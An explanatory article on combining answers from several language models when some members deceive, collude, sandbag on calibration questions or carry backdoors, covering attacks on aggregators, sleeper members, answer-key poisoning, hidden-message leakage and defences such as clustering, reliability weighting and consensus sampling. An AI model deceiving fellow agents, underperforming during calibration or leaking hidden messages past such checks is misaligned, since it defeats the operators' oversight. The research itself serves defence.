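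Six open models arranged in three layers scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday instructions, while GPT-4o scored 57.5%. The score is the length-adjusted share of answers that a GPT-4 judge prefers to those of an earlier GPT-4. The score was clearly lower when the final model only picked the best of the proposers' answers, so writing a new answer accounts for much of the benefit.

With the same six proposers and two layers, scores ranged from 41.5% to 61.3% depending on which aggregator wrote the final answer. WizardLM was the best proposer of the six but only the third-best aggregator. *Attention-MoA* (2026), a later version of the design, reports scores from 78.33% to 91.15% across aggregators. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on the benchmark on its own but was the worst aggregator, so an operator cannot choose an aggregator by how well it answers questions itself.

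### Reading instead of counting

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) gives an example of one deceptive member distorting the merged answer. Asked what soil suits a cactus, two honest members recommended a mix that drains well. A deceptive third member claimed that cacti prefer clay and silt, and cited invented research. A vote would have favored the well-draining mix two to one. The aggregator instead wrote that the matter was under debate and recommended a balance between the two, which no member had proposed. The same kind of deception failed on a simple arithmetic problem about eggs, where the aggregator could do the subtraction itself.

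*Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) proposes reducing invented compromises by having a second model check whether each sentence of the merged answer is supported. If the second model checks against the original answers, it can catch a compromise that none of them contains, but it will accept a false claim that appears in one of them.

An attacker who cannot corrupt the aggregator may still change its decision by corrupting one member, if that member's report is persuasive enough. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, measured this with older models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5. One model read the answers and reasons of five others, some instructed to argue for a wrong answer, and then gave its own answer. Most models resisted one or two such opponents, but their accuracy fell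 sharply when there were three, much as a majority vote's would.

The length of an argument also mattered, although it would make no difference to a vote. When a single opponent wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on questions whose text contained the answer. More capable opponents reduced accuracy more. Arguments that stressed expertise or logic also swayed the 14-billion-parameter model further, but not the 7-billion one, so a more capable model may be easier to influence in some ways.

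An aggregator that can work out the answer itself is harder to mislead. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) replaced one of three members with one that deliberately answered exam questions wrongly, and accuracy fell by 2.86 to 10 points depending on the design. These drops would fit a test of only 70 questions, where the smallest would be two questions. Models do much worse when they have to rely on what they read. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), GPT-5 searched a simulated internet, and one false article among thousands of truthful ones cut its accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%.

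### One deceptive member in seven

Wolf and colleagues tested a 3-3-1 arrangement of three proposers, three second-layer models and one aggregator. The models were mainly Llama 3.1, Mixtral and WizardLM, all from 2024 and far weaker than current ones. On AlpacaEval, the deceptive members argued against the other answers or for the opposite conclusion.

The other task used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. Honest members received the passage and the correct answer, but could give only hints and explanations. The aggregator received the question, the four options and the second layer's explanations, but not the passage. Wolf and colleagues used two kinds of deceptive member. A promoter received a wrong answer marked as correct and argued for it, so it also represents an honest member that is mistaken. An opposer also argued against the correct answer, and could depart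 from the passage.

On AlpacaEval, one deceptive model in the second layer cut the win rate from 49.2% to 37.9%, about what the aggregator scores alone (38.1%). Another model decides the wins, so the drop measures lost quality as judged by that model, not how often answers are false. On the reading task, where each member had a different part of the passage, one opposer cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%, compared with 37.9% for the aggregator alone. The paper's detailed results give 97.2% for the honest group, which would make the drop slightly larger.

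The opposer was only one of seven members, but it wrote one of the three explanations the aggregator read. In a vote among those three members, the two honest ones would still have beaten it. Accuracy was 89.4% when the opposer's explanation was left out, along with that member's part of the passage, so the lie did far more harm than the missing information.

The fall to 44.3% is also the worst case Wolf and colleagues found for a single deceiver. With Llama 70B as the aggregator and the whole passage available to every member, one deceiver left accuracy at 87.8%. Splitting the passage among members lowered this to 80.2%. Accuracy fell to 68.5% when the deceiver ignored what the first layer had written, and to 44.3% when Mixtral replaced Llama as the aggregator. Splitting the passage probably helps a deceiver because no other member has read the part it misrepresents.

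### Larger aggregators and better-placed deceivers

Larger aggregators resisted better on the reading task when every member had the whole passage, but most of the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Llama aggregator | No opposers | One opposer | Three opposers | Six opposers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 98.2% | 71.8% | 23.0% | 4.4% |
| 70 billion | 97.4% | 87.8% | 39.2% | 8.2% |
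| 405 billion | 99.0% | 91.8% | 43.0% | 8.4% |

The single opposer is in the second layer. Of the group of three, two are in the first layer and one is in the second. A larger aggregator helped less on AlpacaEval, where one deceptive Mixtral model lowered the smallest aggregator's score by 6.2 points and the scores of the two larger ones by 4.5 points each.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that stronger deceivers do more damage, though the relation is not consistent in their results. Turning the largest Llama model from honest to deceptive lowered the AlpacaEval score by 11.3 points. The drop was 7.0 points for the smallest Llama model but only 4.5 for Mixtral, which is larger.

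The effect of a deceiver's position depends on whether the deceiver reads the other answers. With three opposers in the second layer, accuracy was 64.2% when they took the first layer's honest explanations into account and 9.0% when they ignored them. Wolf and colleagues infer that reading honest explanations weakens a model's deception.

With three opposers in the first layer, accuracy was only 23.2%, half the 46.2% that the aggregator reaches with no explanations. This happened even though every explanation the aggregator read came from an honest member who had the passage and the correct answer. The honest members had been told to take the earlier explanations into account and never to state the answer. The opposers would probably have less effect if honest members could state it. Still, an honest majority in the last layer does not protect the aggregator if that layer passes on what deceptive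 members wrote earlier.

### Four defences

Wolf and colleagues propose four defences that act on the answers before the aggregator reads them. None needs labelled examples of deception.

Cluster & Filter turns each of the three answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard clustering method then divides the answers into two groups. The program discards the smaller group, and the aggregator reads only the larger one. Cluster & Prompt forms the same groups but keeps all the answers. The aggregator's prompt includes the groupings, and the aggregator decides which answers to use.

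The other two defences run the aggregator repeatedly on different selections of the answers, an idea borrowed from the election of the Doge of Venice. Three answers give seven selections: each answer alone, each pair, and all three together. In Dropout & Vote, the aggregator answers once for each selection, and the most common of the seven results becomes the final answer. Dropout & Cluster is for answers that cannot be counted as votes. It splits the seven results into two groups by their embeddings, discards the smaller group and has the aggregator merge the results in the larger one.

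Dropout should help if, for example, one of the three members is deceptive. Three of the seven selections leave the deceiver out, and Wolf and colleagues assume that these always give the correct result. The selection containing only the deceiver's answer gives a wrong result. The vote therefore goes wrong only if the deceiver also wins all three selections that mix its answer with honest ones. If it wins each independently with probability p, the vote is right with probability 1 − p³.

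| Defence | Runs of the aggregator | Reading, Mixtral aggregator | Reading, Llama 70B aggregator | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 44% | 69% | 37.9% |
| Cluster & Prompt | 1 | 55% | 77% | – |
| Dropout & Vote | 7 | 61% | 82% | – |
| Dropout & Cluster | 8 | 80% | 90% | 50.1% |
| Cluster & Filter | 1 | 82% | 90% | 50.2% |
| No deceptive member | 1 | 92% | 95% | 49.2% |

On the reading task with Mixtral, Cluster & Filter recovered 38 of the 48 points lost, and on AlpacaEval it recovered all of the loss. Cluster & Prompt formed the groups in the same way but told the aggregator which answer stood apart instead of removing it, and it recovered only 11 of the 48 points.

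Dropout & Vote did worse than the formula suggests. The deceiver won half of the undefended cases with Mixtral. With p at one half, the formula gives the vote an accuracy of 88%, but the measured accuracy was 61%. The formula's assumption of independence is doubtful, because the same aggregator reads the same deceptive text each time. A deceiver may also win more often against one honest answer than against two.

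Wolf and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the members in the last layer are deceptive. If two of three collude and write similar answers, Cluster & Filter discards the honest answer and gives the colluders full control. The published tests cover only a single deceiver placed directly before the aggregator, so they do not show whether the defences work when the deception starts in the first layer and honest members repeat it.

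Filtering can also discard a good answer when there is no attack. Dividing three answers into two groups normally leaves one on its own, so the filter discards an answer even when all three are honest. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out that an honest specialist's answer may differ because the specialist saw information that the others did not. In code review, the discarded answer could come from the only reviewer who found a flaw. The loss was small on the reading task, but there the honest members already knew the correct answer.

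### Stronger aggregators in 2026

Using a newer model as the aggregator does not solve the problem if it sees only other models' reports. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) had one model mislead a second, which then reported to an aggregator. The questions were about invented stories, so the aggregator could not know the answers from its training. Five aggregators, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were wrong 94.7 to 98.0% of the time. When they also received the original text, they made no errors in 780 trials. The aggregator had only one report and no honest majority to draw on, so the experiment tests the effect of access to evidence, not the ability to weigh conflicting answers.

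A second experiment used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a false record planted among its files. When Opus 5 read the files itself, it accepted the false record in 1 of 180 cases. When the cheaper Haiku 4.5 read them and reported back, Opus 5 accepted the record in 75 cases. Haiku mentioned in 96 of its reports, just over half, that the record lacked its usual proof of origin, but Opus 5 still accepted the record in 21 of those cases. There were no errors when a second copy of Opus 5 was the reader.

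Reading all the original material would remove much of the reason for delegating. Wang and Mannby tried less laborious safeguards in 40 trials each. The system was wrong 15 times without a safeguard, 3 times with a verifier that required quotations from the original record, and once with a verifier that had only been warned that the files might be unreliable. The difference between 3 errors and 1 could easily be chance.

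*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) reports the test closest to the one by Wolf and colleagues. A manager model divided each task among four groups of ten agents, some of them running on GPT-5.6 models, and merged each group's replies into a summary. Two agents in one group were malicious. They didn't know the honest replies, the aggregation rule or the manager's model, but they refined their replies by testing them on an imitation of the system. On news tasks, they made the final answer wrong 61% of the time and obtained a specific false answer 49% of the time. If a majority vote had decided the group's answer, two malicious agents could not have outvoted eight honest ones that agreed.

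### Choosing the most typical answer

Wang, Chen and Gong propose a rule, SecMAS, that replaces the manager's judgement. It computes an embedding for each reply and uses these to measure how similar the replies are to each other. With m replies, of which at most f are malicious, it adds up each reply's similarity to the m − f − 2 others closest to it and selects the reply with the highest total. With ten replies and two malicious agents, each reply's score depends on its six nearest neighbours, so the two agents cannot get a reply selected just by giving similar ones. In the tests, SecMAS reduced the success of every attack, including those designed against it, to nearly zero.

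The proof gives a weaker assurance than the tests. If every honest reply has a similarity of more than 1 − ε to the correct answer, the selected reply has a similarity of more than 1 − C²ε, where

C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)).

For ten replies and an ε of 0.02, the guaranteed similarity is about 0.80 with two malicious agents and 0.50 with four, and there is no guarantee with five. The proof assumes that honest agents are usually close to the correct answer, so the guarantee doesn't cover an error that most of them share.

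An aggregator that selects one reply cannot write a better one, which was the original appeal of the mixture of agents, though Wang, Chen and Gong found no large loss of quality on their own tasks. A harder problem is that answers with similar embeddings can reach different conclusions. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the change an attacker needs to make to an answer may be smaller than the differences among honest answers. For example, a review that copies the honest ones almost word for word but changes "unsafe" to "safe" could look more typical than an honest review in unusual wording.

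## A council that weighs each member by its record

Voting and selecting the most typical answer both fail once corrupted members outnumber honest ones. An aggregator can still choose the honest minority's answer if it has a record of which members have usually been wrong. Stan and Napoletano (2026) built such an aggregator for a council of three models in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*.

Each model first proposes an answer with its reasons. In each of the next two rounds, it reads the earlier moves and then proposes an answer, challenges another member's answer or concedes to it. The aggregator counts only who supported or opposed which answer, with proposals and concessions as support and challenges as opposition. It ignores the prose and the stated confidence. Unlike a model that merges answers, it cannot be swayed directly by a persuasive argument, though the other members can be,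 because they read the prose. Nor can a member gain weight by claiming to be certain, which a corrupted juror could do in a confidence-weighted jury.

### From a record to a weight

The operator first gives the council about 25 questions with known answers. A member's reliability r is the share of its moves that were consistent with the correct answer. When a question has two possible answers, the member's weight is

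w = log(r / (1 − r)).

A member that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that this rule is the best possible for independent voters whose reliabilities are known.

Suppose two corrupted members with a reliability of 0.2 back answer A, and one honest member with a reliability of 0.65 backs B. Their weights are −1.39, −1.39 and 0.62. A scores −2.77 and B scores 0.62, so B wins even though the vote was two to one for A. If the members err independently and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability of B is 97%. The honest member's vote alone would make that probability only 65%, so most of the evidence for B comes from the corrupted members' votes for A. If the corrupted members always give the same answer, their votes count as one piece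 of evidence, and the probability of B falls to 88%.

Since 25 questions give only a rough estimate, Stan and Napoletano replace r in the formula with

μ = b + κ(r − r̄),

where r̄ is the council's average reliability. They choose b, which is slightly above one half, and κ by testing different values on the labelled questions. In one case that they work through, b is 0.52 and κ is 1. With these values, the weights in the example become −0.53, −0.53 and 1.52, and B still wins.

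In that case, the claim was true, but two corrupted members called it false. The honest member switched to "false" in the second round, then switched back. A vote returned "false", while the weighted count returned "true" with 89% confidence. Two thirds of the evidence came from the corrupted members' moves.

### Little gain when everyone is honest

The main council consisted of Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, all much weaker than current leading models. Stan and Napoletano tested it on three sets of 500 true-or-false claims, running each set three times. They also tested it on 300 yes/no/maybe biomedical questions from PubMedQA and 500 four-option exam questions from MMLU.

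Without an attack, weighting raised accuracy on the claims from 73.4% for a plurality vote to 75.1%. The best single member reached 74.4%, statistically a tie. On PubMedQA and MMLU, the plurality vote was about half a point better than weighting. ArgLLMs, in which one model builds and scores arguments for each claim without consulting the council, did best on the claims at 78.8%, but it needs extra model calls.

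The weighted council's confidence was much more accurate than the vote's. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are right, was 0.016, compared with 0.160 for the vote. The vote gives unanimous verdicts full confidence, although 18% of them were wrong. An operator can get the same benefit without weighting members. When Stan and Napoletano used the same labels to adjust the vote's confidence, its calibration error fell to 0.006.

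### Two corrupted members out of three

Weighting made a far larger difference under attack. Stan and Napoletano told one or two members the correct answer and instructed them to argue for the most defensible wrong one. These members were also told to challenge anyone who defended the correct answer, concede to allies and otherwise behave like ordinary members. Between 87% and 100% of their proposals were wrong. They behaved the same way on the labelled questions, so their records included these wrong answers.

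| Aggregator | Claims, no attack | Claims, two corrupted | PubMedQA, two corrupted | MMLU, two corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 73.4% | 36.9% | 20.9% | 43.3% |
| Model that merges the members' arguments | 71.8% | 48.3% | 22.7% | 66.1% |
| Vote among members that beat chance on the labelled questions | 72.6% | 66.1% | 57.0% | 68.3% |
| One reliability per member | 75.1% | 73.4% | 47.1% | 69.8% |
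| Separate reliabilities for each answer | 75.8% | 89.2% | 84.0% | 72.1% |
| Logistic regression on the same counts | 75.1% | 86.5% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| Reliabilities inferred without labels | 65.9% | 17.8% | 28.2% | 0.1% |

The version with separate reliabilities records how often a member chooses each answer when a given answer is correct. It can learn, for instance, that a member answers "maybe" whenever the correct answer is "yes". This helps less on MMLU, where option A means something different in every question. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that learns from the labels how to combine the counts, did better there. It also beat the single-reliability version in all three attacked columns.

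On the claims, the version with separate reliabilities did better with two corrupted members than with none, because the corrupted members knew the correct answer and consistently opposing it gave it away. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) had already used malicious human workers' answers to improve accuracy. But a real attacker may not know the right answer, or may lie only some of the time. In a simulation with two corrupted members, Stan and Napoletano varied the share of moves that were lies. The single-reliability version's accuracy fell to 68.4% when 40% of the moves were lies and rose to 91.5% when all were, so lying some of the time is a better attack on this aggregator than always lying. Plurality did worse in both cases, at 59.6% and 16.3%.

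ArgLLMs kept its 78.8% accuracy in the council attack only because it doesn't use the council's output. When the researchers corrupted the model that writes its arguments, its accuracy fell by 24 to 28 points.

Deliberation helped the attackers. With two corrupted members on PubMedQA, the honest member switched to their answer 35% of the time. Counting only the opening proposals raised the single-reliability version's accuracy on the claims from about 73% to 93%, and helped in 11 of 12 comparisons across datasets and versions. The protection therefore comes from weighting the first answers, before the members influence each other. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) reports similar pressure among Llama models solving hard mathematics problems. Honest members abandoned 13.6% of their correct answers without a malicious peer and 30.8% with one. Replacing one honest Llama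 model with an honest model from another family cut this share to 6.1%. On the same problems, a malicious peer made almost no difference to a panel of GPT-4.1 models (9.1%, compared with 8.7% without one), but on SciBench, a set of science problems, it raised the share from 0.4% to 7.3%.

### Members that change after calibration

A record protects the council only while the members keep behaving as they did when the operator measured them. Stan and Napoletano tested sleepers, members that behave well on the labelled questions and turn hostile afterwards. With two sleepers, the single-reliability version was right on 17% of claims and plurality on 37%. Part of this gap probably comes from counting the later rounds, when the honest member may have yielded. In the main attack, a version that trusted all three members equally also did worse than plurality, at 20.5%.

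Refitting the weights on newer labelled questions limits the damage. Accuracy rose to 45% when a fifth of the labelled questions came from after the change, and to 72% when all of them did. The version with separate reliabilities recovered more slowly because it has more numbers to estimate, reaching 26% and 90% at the same two points. Comparing its old and new estimates revealed the change when a fifth of the labels were new, but not when a tenth were.

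Corruption that moves between members is harder to detect. In another simulation, two randomly chosen members were hostile on each question, so all three built up equally bad records. The formula for μ compares each member with the council's average, so it gave all three the same positive weight. When the hostile members always lied, the single-reliability version was right 30% of the time. The version with separate reliabilities was right 81% of the time because it does not compare members with the average and could detect that the whole council was usually wrong. When 40% of the hostile members' moves were lies, neither version beat plurality, which was right 56% of the time.

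Attackers can also stay hostile but change which wrong answers they favour. The version with separate reliabilities scored 84.2% on PubMedQA when the attackers chose wrong answers in a consistent way. When they switched after calibration, it scored between 52.8% and 57.8% across PubMedQA and MMLU. The single-reliability version held up better because it records only how often a member is wrong.

### Control of the answer key

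Labelling the questions is now a decisive step, since anyone who controls the recorded answers controls the weights. Suppose the honest member in the earlier example was right on 16 of 25 two-option questions, and the two corrupted members gave identical answers and were right on 5. An attacker picks seven questions that the honest member got right and the others got wrong, and reverses the recorded answers. The honest member is now recorded as right on 9 questions and each of the others on 12. The simple formula then gives A a score of −0.16 and B −0.58, so the verdict changes to A without the attacker altering any model.

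Negative weights also let a corrupted member attack the council without tampering with the answer key, by deliberately failing the labelled questions and later telling the truth. Suppose its reliability is 0.2, the other two members have 0.65, and all three correctly back B. Under the simple formula, B scores 0.62 + 0.62 − 1.39 = −0.15 while A scores zero, so the council rejects a correct unanimous answer. With the adjusted weights from the worked case, B would win by only 0.15. An operator can prevent this by ignoring members with bad records instead of reversing their votes, but a vote that excluded members at or below chance was right on only 66.1% of claims under attack (third row of the table).

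The choice of questions matters as much as their answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) combined three real models with five synthetic ones, including some that were reliable in general but confidently wrong about economics. Each model gave a probability for every answer. Its weight depended on the average log probability it had given to the correct answers on labelled questions, a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily. The weights are always positive, so a bad record reduces a member's influence but never reverses its vote.

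On economics questions, a majority vote was right 71.6% of the time. Weights based on each model's overall record raised this to 84.7%, and separate weights for each subject raised it to 88.9%. To set separate weights, the operator has to know which subjects to separate and have labelled questions for each. A code reviewer that is reliable except on login code would keep its good record if none of the labelled changes involved logins. Zheng and Zhang note that the weights may not carry over if the labelled questions differ from those the council faces in use.

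The record can also be wrong by accident. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models to estimate probabilities for prediction-market questions whose outcomes were already known. The large commercial models appeared 35.8% better than the small local ones. On questions settled after every model's training data ended, the gap was only 8.9%. Much of the apparent advantage may therefore have come from models that had seen the outcomes in training. Using old public questions for calibration could give such models too much weight.

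### Inferring reliability from agreement

Labels are expensive, so many methods estimate each member's reliability from the answers alone. Most build on a procedure that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Like the method of Balasubramanian and colleagues, it starts with guessed answers and improves them in rounds, but each round simply weights the members by how often they agree with the current guess.

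Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, found that inferring weights from agreement can work as well as fitting them on labels when no member is hostile. They combined nine small models on 1,560 questions, using eight sampled answers from each model. Equal weights gave 71.4% accuracy, weights inferred from agreement gave 76.9%, and weights fitted on labels gave 76.2%. The difference between the last two was not significant once the researchers allowed for variation in the fitting.

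When questions have two possible answers, an operator cannot tell from agreement alone whether the majority is honest or colluding. If three members with reliabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.65 answer independently, the first two agree 68% of the time, and each agrees with the third 41% of the time. Reliabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.35 produce the same figures. Replacing each reliability r with 1 − r and swapping the two answers leaves the probability of every voting pattern unchanged, so the operator cannot find out which version is true by asking more unlabelled questions. When Stan and Napoletano ran the procedure against two corrupted members, it chose the coalition's version and was right 17.5% of the time. Reversing all its verdicts would have made it right 82.5% of the time. If the operator chose between those two versions by checking five answers, the choice would be correct about 96% of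 the time.

More possible answers remove this exact symmetry. Rozza and colleagues prove that agreement can then reveal how reliable each member is, even if every member does worse than chance, provided that members err independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong answers. Colluders who all name the same wrong answer break both conditions. On MMLU, the label-free procedure followed the colluders on every question and was right 0.1% of the time.

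Even without an attack, the reliabilities that best explain the members' agreement can be badly wrong. When Rozza and colleagues gave the procedure one answer per model, it reached 72.3% accuracy from its usual starting point. Other starting points led to reliabilities that fitted the answers better but gave only about 9% accuracy. Comparing verdicts with the plurality's can reveal these wrong estimates, because the two rarely match, but a colluding majority would pass that check.

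Another approach is to discount members that agree suspiciously often. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, studied 13 agents built on five underlying models and counted agents that shared a model as roughly one vote. On 10,000 MMLU questions, this raised accuracy from 67.4% for a majority vote to 70.7%. Discounting helped here because the largest group, six agents built on one Llama model, was the weakest. Across 2,852 smaller panels, it helped when the largest group was weaker than the other agents and hurt when that group was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish these cases without labels. On three of the four benchmarks, using 20 labelled questions to choose the best agent beat every aggregator tested.

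*CARE* (2026) tries to separate quality from influences that affect all judges, such as a preference for long or formal text. But *AGORA* (2026), which also learns its weights from the judges alone, warns that its results inherit any bias all the judges share. Rewarding agreement could also encourage shared bias. *Crowd & Prejudice* (2012) shows that when a system scores workers without known answers, they can coordinate on labels that reveal nothing about the truth. A model trained to earn weight in such a council would have the same incentive to coordinate.

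A few trusted judgements can replace the assumption of an honest majority. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) has the operator rate a small number of items after the workers have rated them. Its guarantees hold even if most workers collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) chooses which items to check so that colluders must either answer correctly or risk being caught and removed.

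Checking randomly chosen decisions after the fact also makes it harder for a sleeper to know when to behave well. But the checks have to be frequent. Suppose an operator checks one decision in 100 and bases the weights on the latest 25 checks. If a coalition turned hostile, it would take part in about 500 decisions before five new checks had replaced even a fifth of the record.

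## Sampling only what several models would have said

Weighing members by their record works only if someone can tell when they were wrong, and for some outputs nobody can. A program may contain a planted security flaw, and an ordinary text or picture may carry a secret message (steganography). Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that no person or AI, however capable, can reliably detect such things by examining the output alone. A panel of judges would therefore let them through under any voting rule.

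Consensus sampling, which Kalai and colleagues proposed in November 2025, uses the probability that each model would have written an output and ignores the models' opinions of it. If one model gives a piece of code a high probability and the others give it almost none, the method will probably not release the code. It may lose a brilliant answer this way, but it can't distinguish a uniquely good model from a malicious one. Kalai and colleagues mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that seemed the most elegant option when the US standards agency NIST adopted it. Years later it turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

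### The algorithm

The operator supplies k models, a number s of them assumed to be safe, and a limit R on the number of tries. The operator doesn't need to know which models are the safe ones. For each prompt, the program does the following:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws a complete answer from it.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models gives to this answer, and sorts these probabilities from lowest to highest.
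3. It divides the average of the s lowest by the average of all k. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the program releases the answer with that probability.
4. If it does not release the answer, it goes back to step 1. After R failed tries, it abstains.

Language models can calculate these probabilities because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. People cannot be members of such a group because, as Adam Kalai pointed out in a talk on the method, nobody can look at a picture of a cat and state the probability that they would have drawn exactly that cat.

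Suppose there are three models and the operator assumes that two are safe. If an answer has probabilities of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12 under the three models, the two lowest probabilities average 0.09 and all three average 0.10, so the program accepts the answer 90% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.001 and 0.001, the two lowest average 0.001 and all three average 0.167, so the program accepts the answer about 0.6% of the time.

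### Why the risk has a limit

The lopsided answer shows how the proof works. The program draws it on 16.7% of tries and accepts 0.6% of those draws, so the chance of releasing it on any one try is 0.001, exactly the average of the two lowest probabilities. The average of all three cancels out because it is both the chance of drawing the answer and the number that step 3 divides by. A corrupted model can make the program draw a harmful answer more often, but the acceptance rate then falls in proportion.

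Now let U be any set of harmful answers, and let pᵢ(U) be the probability that model i gives an answer in U. On one try, the program releases a particular answer with a probability equal to the average of its s lowest probabilities. No group of s models can have a lower average for that answer. Adding up over all the answers in U, the chance of releasing a harmful answer on one try is therefore at most the average of pᵢ(U) over any group of s models, including the s safest. With at most R tries, the total risk is

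q(U) ≤ R × (1/s) Σ pᵢ(U), summed over the s safest models.

The proof works for every possible U, so nobody has to define or recognise harm. If the two safe models each produce a certain kind of hidden flaw once in a million answers and R is 10, the program releases an answer with that flaw at most once in 100,000 prompts, whatever the third model does. The bound is less useful for common failures. In the talk, Kalai suggested 5% as a rough chance that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, succeeds against today's models. With R at 10, the limit would be 50%.

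The number of models an attacker must corrupt follows the same trade-off as the approval rules in the merge example. Assuming that s of the k models are safe corresponds to requiring k − s + 1 approvals. If that many corrupted models always give the same harmful answer, the program is likely to release it. If s models are corrupted, they can force the program to abstain every time. With five models and s set to 3, an attacker must corrupt three models to do either.

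### How often the program abstains

If the chance of releasing some answer on each try is Z, the program abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. When Z is 0.3 and R is 10, this is 2.8%. When Z is 0.03, it is 74%, and the operator would have to raise R to about 117 to bring it back to 2.8%. That would raise the limit on risk from 10 to about 117 times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can reduce either the abstention rate or the worst-case risk without increasing the other.

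Z depends on how much the models overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lower of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never give the same answer. Kalai and colleagues show that if two safe models out of three overlap by at least 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, even if the third model acts to force abstention. The program then abstains on at most 35% of prompts when R is 10 and at most 0.5% when R is 50. In general, limiting abstention this way requires a majority of safe models that overlap, but the limit on risk does not depend on overlap.

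Harmless models may overlap very little in long answers. Two models might differ only in how often they use one of two synonyms, with the first choosing it 60% of the time and the second 40%. Their overlap is 80% for a single choice, about 4% after 100 independent choices, and about 6 in a million after 500. Kalai and colleagues reply that a good model tends to continue in whatever style an answer began, so small differences need not add up like this. They also expect more overlap in short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no verdict or a chemical formula.

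### What happened with real models

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested the method on two language models fine-tuned to end every answer with a joke. They also trained one to begin its answers with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, although it had up to 64 tries at each. Nearly every answer from one model began with a word that the other would almost never write there. The other model might well have written the rest of the answer, but the program accepts or rejects each answer as a whole.

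In another test, they trained four models on the same health questions, one with harmful answers and three with sound ones. When s was 1 and R was 20, the program answered 2 of 80 medical requests. When s was 3, it answered 78, and one of those answers was harmful. The researchers could set s correctly to 3 because they knew that three models were sound. Those three were also trained on identical data and differed only in random seed, so they probably overlapped far more than models from separate developers would. With two or three harmful models in the group and s set to 1, the program answered only 1 of 80 requests.

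The program abstained much less in a test of hidden preferences, where Narang and colleagues had trained one model to favour pandas and another to favour eagles, but it let more of the preference through than another rule they tested. This fits the theory, because the original model already named an eagle as its favourite animal about 20% of the time, and a limit of several times 20% rules out very little.

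Overlap is easier to arrange if the same people train all the models. The algorithm grew out of a method for preventing copyright infringement that Vyas, Kakade and Barak described in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). They split a set of small photographs into two halves and added many copies of one picture to each half, using a different picture for each, to stand for copyrighted works. They then trained an image model on each half and a third model on the whole set. The third model reproduced both pictures. Their program released an image only if the third model gave it at most 2^500 times the probability that each of the other two gave it. This rejected 3.5% of images, and none of the 2,000 they sampled from the filtered model was a copy.

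Even a limit as loose as a factor of 2^500 may offer some protection, since Vyas and colleagues estimate that a model trained without a particular picture would reproduce it exactly with a probability of around 2^−7680. The copies also stood out, because the probabilities fell into two separate groups. The researchers had trained all three models with the same random noise to make them more alike.

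### What an answer can still hide

A corrupted model may use the choice of answer to send a hidden message. Kalai and colleagues prove that it can add at most log₂(R + 1) bits to each response, or about 3.5 bits when R is 10. They show that the algorithm gives the same results as drawing R answers from the safe models alone and then letting the corrupted models pick one of them or none, which is a choice among R + 1 options.

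The limit applies to a single prompt, so leakage can build up over repeated calls. At 3.5 bits per response, a 256-bit encryption key could leak in about 75 responses. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) shows that the related copyright guarantee also does not cover a user who sends many prompts, and that a model can satisfy the guarantee and still enable verbatim copying.

When the program abstains, users can also weaken the limit on risk by repeating the prompt until it answers, which has the same effect as removing the cap on tries. The limit then becomes 1/Z times the safe models' average risk instead of R times. This is harmless if Z is 0.3, since 1/Z is only 3.3, but if Z is 0.001, the limit rises from 10 times the average to 1,000 times. To keep the original limit, an operator has to count repeated requests as further tries, including reworded ones, which are harder to recognise.

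Sending refused prompts to a single model is no safer. In the medical test with s set to 1, that model alone would have answered at least 78 of the 80 requests. With this fallback, an attacker who can cause abstentions could steer chosen requests to the model.

### Methods that always answer

Since abstaining is such a drawback, other researchers have tried to remove it. Narang and colleagues compare the models at every token instead of once per answer. One version takes the lowest probability that any model gives each possible next token, rescales these to add up to one, and samples from the result. Another changes a token's probability from the original, untuned model's value only if every fine-tuned model has moved it in the same direction. In the medical test, this second version answered every request and gave 3 or 4 harmful answers out of 80, whether one, two or three of the four models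 had learned harmful advice.

Requiring only three of the four models to support each token was riskier. The number of harmful answers was 1, 13 and 36 with one, two and three harmful models respectively. The stricter rule also has a weak point, because the original model determines the output whenever the others disagree. Anyone who corrupted that model before the fine-tuning could influence the result without touching the four later models.

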